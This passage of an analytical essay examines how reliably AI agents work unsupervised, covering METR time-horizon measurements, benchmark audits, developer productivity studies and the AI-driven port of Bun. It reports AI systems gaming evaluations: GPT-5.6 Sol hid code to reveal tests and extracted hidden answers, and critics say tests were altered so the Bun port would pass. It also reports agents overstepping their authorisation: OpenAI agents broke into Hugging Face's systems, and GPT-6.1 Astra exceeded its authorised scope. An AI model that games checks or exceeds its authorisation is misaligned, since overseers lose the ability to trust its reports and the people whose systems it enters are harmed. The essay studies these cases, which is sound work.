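| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
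| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The first three rows are estimates that METR (2026) published in January with its current task suite. They predate a March correction that lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. The next three rows come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October.

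The growth is far too large for measurement error to explain, but the individual figures are imprecise. METR has few very long tasks and calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. When it changed its task suite and testing software in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate.

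Time horizons also measure progress unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in ability.

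#### Cheating

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The score then depends on how the evaluator treats such runs. Suppose a model honestly solves four tasks out of ten, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates is clearly right, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR reported that the choice greatly affected Sol's horizon and did not consider the resulting figures robust.

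In September, METR based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. A larger revision followed on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

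### Does an agent become safer as it goes?

A time horizon says little about tasks much shorter or longer than itself. To fill in the rest of the curve, Toby Ord borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis. It is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. Success then halves with every additional T50 of task length:

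S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord also pictures a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is only 3 hours 6 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had already found a similar gap in other models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's formula makes them about three times shorter.

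Gus Hamilton then fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

This is the Weibull distribution. If k is 1, it reduces to Ord's formula, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this result probably overturned his hypothesis. He also noted that newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task but about the same k.

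The table compares the curves for a model with a 16-hour horizon. The values of k and b are chosen so that the second and third curves also match METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 64 hours | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 14 min | 5 h 9 min | 6% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.69 | 2 min | 3 h 6 min | 16% | 3% |
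| METR's curve, b = 0.84 | 4 min | 3 h 6 min | 24% | 13% |

For a 160-hour job, about a month of full-time work, the constant-rate model predicts one success in a thousand attempts, and METR's curve predicts one in eight. A success rate of one in eight might be useful to someone who can check the results and try several times. On short tasks, the constant-rate model instead predicts the highest success rate.

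When fitted to all of METR's data rather than to two points, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but says the data cannot settle the choice. Neither curve is very reliable at a 99% success rate. For example, a Weibull with k at 0.37 implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than one second.

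#### What the curve cannot show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that Hamilton's result doesn't imply that agents become steadier as they work through a task. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that, at every task length, an agent never fails on half of the tasks and has a constant half-life of one hour on the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 53% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate drops steeply and then levels off, as it would if the agent became less likely to fail the longer it worked, even though its failure rate on any given task never changes. Real agents do vary this much across tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about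 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Repeated runs can get around this problem. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes in a row at a given length are as likely as one success on tasks twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, one long run should succeed more often than two short ones both do, and if it rises, less often. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence indicated a rising rate. The newer data were less clear, and when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a definite rise.

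The test has weaknesses. It assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues, which METR's data cannot confirm. An apparent rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. Its negative point is still sound, because standard results in survival analysis show that although Hamilton's curve may describe how success varies with task length, it can't show that an agent is more dependable in its tenth hour than in its first.

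### Staying within the assignment

An unsupervised agent has to finish its task by permitted means, and a time horizon doesn't measure whether it does. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating stayed within METR's tests, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI built an evaluation based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards it has in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI ran the test itself. A 0% result is also weak evidence unless it comes from a great many runs. Even 300 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, and only for situations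 like those in the test.

The improvement did not reliably carry over to the next version. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not consistently stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. To OpenAI's credit, its testing caught the problem before release. The case also shows that a model can get worse at following instructions from one version to the next while its other abilities improve.

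OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the shelving of version 6.1 became public. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on professional tasks, at a lower cost. Those scores measure the quality of finished work, so they can't show whether OpenAI has solved the problem that stopped version 6.1.

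### Is reliability keeping pace?

By METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time has grown at roughly the same rate as the length they can complete 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Early 2026 results seemed to break this pattern, as the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold, raising the ratio between them from 6 to 10. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the trend, debated whether reliability had started to lag, and one reported that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures. The ratio fell back to about 5 with Mythos Preview, which fits that explanation, but the model's 50% figure is only a lower bound, so the true ratio could be higher.

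METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so they are not fully independent. The ratio between them depends only on b, the curve's steepness. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend but hasn't measured them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

If the trends run in parallel, agents reach high reliability at a given task length a fixed time after they reach 50% success. With horizons doubling every four months, the delay before 99% success would be about two years on the constant-rate model and about three on the Weibull curve in the table. Proponents can fairly call that soon, but an impressive 50% horizon would still come years before dependable work on tasks of the same length.

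### How reliable does unsupervised work have to be?

The answer depends on what a failure costs and whether anyone would notice it. If a completed task is worth V and an undetected failure costs L, leaving the agent alone pays only when its success rate is above

L / (L + V)

If a failure costs as much as a success is worth, the threshold is 50%. If it costs 99 times as much, as a payment to the wrong account might, the threshold is 99%. The formula leaves out the cost of running the agent, which would raise the threshold further.

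Low reliability matters less when failed attempts do no harm and the user can check results easily and reliably, because the user can discard failures and try again. An agent that succeeds half the time then needs two attempts on average. But retrying helps only if another attempt has a real chance of succeeding. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so running it again on those would not help.

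Consistency is therefore worth measuring directly. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test built from real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard for the model, that would correspond to 91% accuracy on a single attempt. That result is impressive, but an analyst who didn't already know the answers would still have to check the work, and checking a spreadsheet properly can take almost as long as making it.

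METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained and come with precise instructions. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. METR's curve for a 16-hour horizon predicts about 70% success on a six-hour task, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is in the direction Naam describes.

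Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

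## Whether AI can build dependable software

Much of the argument about self-improvement depends on software, because AI systems are built with it. A model's abilities are in its weights, but ordinary code prepares the training data, runs gradient descent on thousands of chips, scores the results and operates the harness. An AI that improves its successor has to change this code many times without breaking it. A mistake that crashes a training run is usually easy to fix, because everybody notices it. A mistake that silently drops a tenth of the data, or marks wrong answers as right, may show up only as a slightly worse model, and developers may build on it for months. The parts also have to work together. Nathan Lambert argues on Interconnects that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers get many ideas to work at once.

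Undetected defects add up over many changes, just as errors do over the steps of a long task. If 1% of changes contain an undetected defect, a thousand changes introduce about ten on average, and the chance of none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the developers add a test suite that catches 80% of these defects and a reviewer who catches 60% of those that get past the tests, the rate of undetected defects falls to 1% × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08%.

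| Checks | Changes | Expected defects | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| Tests catch 80% | 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| Tests, then a reviewer who catches 60% of the rest | 1,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Tests, then a reviewer who catches 20% of the rest | 1,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Tests, then a reviewer who catches 60% of the rest | 3,000 | 2.4 | 9% |

A reviewer might catch only 20% of defects because the reviewer and the tests miss the same kinds of errors, which is a risk if one model writes the code, the tests and the review. Tripling the number of changes also cancels the benefit of careful review. For a 99% chance of no defects in 1,000 changes, at most about one change in 100,000 can be defective.

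Hardly any large program is free of defects, whoever wrote it, and most defects do limited harm because someone eventually finds and fixes them. AI-written code therefore doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Its usefulness depends more on how serious its defects are, how long they last, and whether anyone is still looking for them.

### What a passing test leaves out

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and the tests check only that the output is in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list will pass. A better test would also check that no names are missing. But somebody has to decide what the list is for before any test can check whether "de Gaulle" belongs under D or G.

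The specification problem is that people have to turn what they want into something precise enough to check, but they often leave things out or discover what they wanted only after seeing the result. Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards makes the problem worse, because a model can earn the reward by exploiting a gap in the check, much as GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests.

Software engineering involves at least three kinds of work: writing code that meets a given requirement, working out the requirement, and keeping a system running for years while its users and the software around it change. Most benchmarks measure only the first.

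### How two coding benchmarks failed

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the standard test of whether models can work on real code. Each problem is an issue that a user reported and a developer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

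Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems reviewed by three engineers each and in 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit that found a higher rate of flawed problems. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's problems have serious flaws.

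In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function with one change, and the tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one.

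The models' training data also included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix, or details of it, for at least some tasks.

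These two faults distort scores in opposite directions, because bad tests reject correct work and models get credit for answers they merely remember. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody could tell how much of the rise came from better engineering.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

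Some task descriptions were vague or misleading, and some tests were too strict. Other tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents chose this fault for only 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

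The audits suggest that even a small change is hard to specify, not that models are poor programmers. Professionals wrote these tests for their own projects, and other professionals had screened the Verified set.

### Code that passes but that a maintainer would reject

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. They care about whether a change works and whether others will be able to understand it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

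The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their judgements were either noisy or stricter than the original reviews. METR corrected for this by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests still would not have been merged, and the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than under automatic scoring.

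The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from wordiness to changes that broke something else or didn't fix the issue. The mix of failures improved with newer models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, a larger share of failures involved code quality and a smaller share involved failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved code quality.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI changes. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, and as of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, included no repeat of the study with later models. The figure of one half may well be out of date,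 but any benchmark that relies only on tests has the same weakness.

#### Security and maintainability

Ordinary tests can miss security flaws because a program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, 89 programming situations that invite well-known security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. The study did not measure people on the same task, which makes that rate hard to interpret. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 student programmers write code with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of the rate today.

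Research on maintainability is also divided. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link AI-written code to technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), more frequent rewriting, and developers who understand their own code less well. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI and found it no harder to extend.

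### What happens when developers use AI

Developers' own impressions of AI tools are unreliable, as METR found in a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers from large, mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

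The developers in Becker and colleagues' study expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but AI almost certainly didn't produce the speed-up the developers thought they had experienced. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their code extremely well and had to meet high standards, and fewer than half had used the AI code editor Cursor before.

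METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. AI would probably have helped most on the missing tasks, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger, though it is unknown by how much. METR is redesigning the study.

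#### A company that set out to double its output

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the product. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so it was close to a best case.

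Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request became larger.

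Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment written by a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

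The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss production failures and poor maintainability. Even a constant defect rate produces more defects when there are more changes, and the number of reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold.

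#### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the amount of software they released. They used data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They estimate that developers who used code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone produced about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

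Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and prepare releases, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. The economists' measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on code (X) and later human effort (H),

output = (½ · X^−3 + ½ · H^−3)^(−1/3)

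If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. The limit applies only as long as people do the later work, so it would loosen if agents became good enough at reviewing and releasing software.

Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may be struggling to find an audience. The data cannot separate these explanations and do not cover software that companies write for themselves.

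### The port of Bun

The most impressive case of large-scale AI software engineering is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025 and uses it inside its coding agent, Claude Code. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that Sumner wanted Rust's better tools for catching memory errors early. He works for Anthropic, as he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

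The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main steps:

1. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, rewrote the code in about two days.
2. Two AI reviews, designed to find fault, checked each commit.
3. The result did not compile, so Claude worked through about 1,600 compiler errors, which took around 12 hours.

Sumner monitored the process for most of the 11 days, reading outputs and having Claude correct its own workflow when something went wrong. Lockwood (2026), who is critical of the project, reports in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the bill was $165,000 at Anthropic's prices and that this doesn't seem to include the cost of running the tests.

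Nobody could have read a million new lines closely in that time. Sumner, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), asks how anyone could responsibly merge so much AI-written code, and begins his answer with Bun's existing test suite. The suite makes a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so it could test the Rust version as well as the Zig one. The old code settled most of the remaining questions, because a port is supposed to behave like the original. Sumner began writing Bun in 2021, so the agents started with about five years of decisions about what the program should do.

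Anthropic reports that the port passed the whole suite before the merge. Nineteen regressions (faults that the old version didn't have) were found afterwards, and the team has fixed them all. That is one known regression for every 28,000 lines of the original, a very good result if the count is complete. According to Techzine, critics said that some of the tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. If so, a 100% pass rate would be weaker evidence than it seems.

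The port worked well enough for daily use. Sumner stated that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) supports this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, where he reports finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code in July.

Releasing a stable public version took much longer than the translation. Sumner had announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but in mid-August users were still waiting, three months after the last stable release. Between 9 and 27 July, the number of unmerged pull requests from the project's AI-driven bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475, by Lockwood's count. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later put the total for the whole project at more than 5,000. Version 1.4 eventually shipped. An October update, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed 166 issues and added a checker for TypeScript code,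 itself a port of an existing program that already had tests.

The late release and the backlog fit the pattern in the field studies, where writing code speeds up far more than the work that follows. They don't prove that the code is bad, since ambitious human projects also run late. The port is strong evidence that agents can write dependable code on a large scale when a thorough specification already exists, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for new software, which doesn't yet have a million checks to test it.

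### Who decides what to build

In ordinary use, people still specify most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

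Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can notice when it breaks one, even if they couldn't write the script themselves.

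The figures need some caution because Claude classified the sessions and Anthropic sells the product. A success counted as verified if, for example, the tests passed or the user confirmed it, but Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. The division of labour may partly reflect habit, since people often make decisions that an agent could have made. Still, the result suggests that knowing what code should do becomes more valuable as code becomes easier to produce.

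### Is robust software engineering unsolved?

Skeptics often say that AI hasn't solved the problem of building dependable software, and people haven't solved it either. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 16% of the problems were seriously flawed. The original version of Bun, written largely before AI agents could do such work, had memory leaks that the port removed. Human software is still dependable enough to run banks and hospitals, because organisations test and review programmers' work, release it gradually and keep ways to undo mistakes.

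AI should meet the same standard, which applies to the whole arrangement and not to each line of code. On the available evidence, the answer differs for the three kinds of work. Agents can now write large amounts of sound code to a clear and well-tested requirement, as the Bun port shows, so skeptics are wrong that AI can produce only prototypes. There is much less evidence that agents can work out a requirement alone, because people mostly did that in the successful cases.

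There is almost no evidence on whether AI can maintain software over many years, because developers have used capable agents heavily only since 2025. Early results suggest that AI helps less with older code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, took place entirely in mature projects.

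The comparison with people is also incomplete because no study here counts serious defects in human and AI code from the same project over several years. Reversals are the nearest substitute, and they favour neither people nor AI. Proponents can fairly expect agents to take over more of the checking, as they have at He's company. But automated review helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the writing model misses, and nobody has published a good measurement of that in everyday work. If an AI laboratory produced several times as many changes and let human review decline in the same way, it would be relying heavily on the untested assumption that automated review catches enough of those mistakes.

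### Proof in place of testing

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing. Engineers write the requirement as a mathematical statement and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Testing cannot do this, because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, which would take around 10^22 years to test at a billion per second.

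The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The program has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools. At that rate per line, a program the size of the old Bun would need more than 1,200 person-years. So little software comes with a proof mainly because proofs take this much work.

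AI could change that, because a proof checker such as Lean is an ideal verifier. Labs can use it to train models by reinforcement learning, as in mathematics, and can rely on the proofs without trusting the model. Less demanding forms of proof are already in everyday use. For example, Rust's compiler rules out classes of memory error in any code that doesn't switch off its checks. This was part of the reason for porting Bun to Rust.

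Proof is also attractive for agents that rewrite their own code. A developer could require every new version of an agent's harness to come with a proof that it never runs a command outside a permitted list. That guarantee would hold however the model behaved, provided the list was right.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. For example, a function meant to sort a list of names could return an empty list and still be proved to return its names in alphabetical order. Someone has to notice that the specification should also forbid losing names. For a large program, the specification can be long enough to contain mistakes. If a model writes both the specification and the code, a person still has to check that the specification matches what was intended.

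A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, extracted secrets from correct programs by exploiting the way processors guess what to do next. Proofs about the programs alone didn't cover this guessing.

Some requirements have no known formal statement. Engineers could in principle prove that a training program calculates its gradients correctly and never mixes test questions into the training data. But they could not prove that the resulting model will be a better researcher than the last one, because nobody knows how to write "better researcher" as a mathematical condition on billions of weights. To find out, they still have to run the model and judge its work.

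## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

In practice, AI systems improve AI systems by trial and selection. A system proposes a change, the new version is run, a verifier scores the result, and the better version is kept. The change may be to a model's weights, an agent's harness, an algorithm that AI development depends on, or the research that leads to the next model. In nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, the verifier stays fixed and people audit the results.

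### Training on self-generated data

Worked solutions by experts are expensive, so developers would like models to write their own. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed how to do this with a method called STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. It requires a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of worked reasoning.

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question, using the examples as a guide.
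2. A program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. The developer trains the original model on all the reasoning that passed.
5. The new model starts again at step 1, until its score stops rising.

A model with 6 billion parameters trained with this loop reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. It reached 60.0% when trained on the answers alone, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger reached 73.0%. Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards works on the same principle, but also makes failed attempts less probable.

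STaR stops improving when the model no longer solves any new questions. The model also learns some bad reasoning, because the filter checks only the final answer. The common-sense questions had five options each, so a random guess would pass a fifth of the time.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a model using its own grades instead of an answer key. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote new requests, gave four responses to each, and scored each response out of five. Training then made responses like the highest-scoring one more probable and responses like the lowest-scoring one less probable. After two rounds, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. But the answers also became more than twice as long, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, so it is unclear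 how much their quality improved.

A model that grades itself can reward its own misconceptions. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Most newer systems in their survey therefore check the model's work externally, for example by running a program or searching a database.

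#### Model collapse

The best-known danger of self-training is model collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense.

Sampling alone can remove rare words from the text that one model writes to train the next. Suppose one word in a thousand is "heron" and a model writes 1,000 words of training text for its successor. The chance that "heron" never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the successor won't learn to use the word from that text, and neither will any later model trained the same way. Real training sets are vastly larger, but they also contain much rarer content, which can be lost in the same way.

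Keeping the original data prevents the worst of it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the human text in every generation, performance declined only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out a simple case exactly, for linear regression. If c is the error of the first model, and each generation's synthetic data *replaces* the previous data, the error after n generations is

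n × c

If the synthetic data are *added* to everything that came before, the error is at most

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, the error is 100c with replacement but at most 1.63c with accumulation, where it never exceeds 1.65c.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a result that even a tiny proportion of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. This is compatible with the finding that the error is bounded, since an error can stop growing without shrinking to zero.

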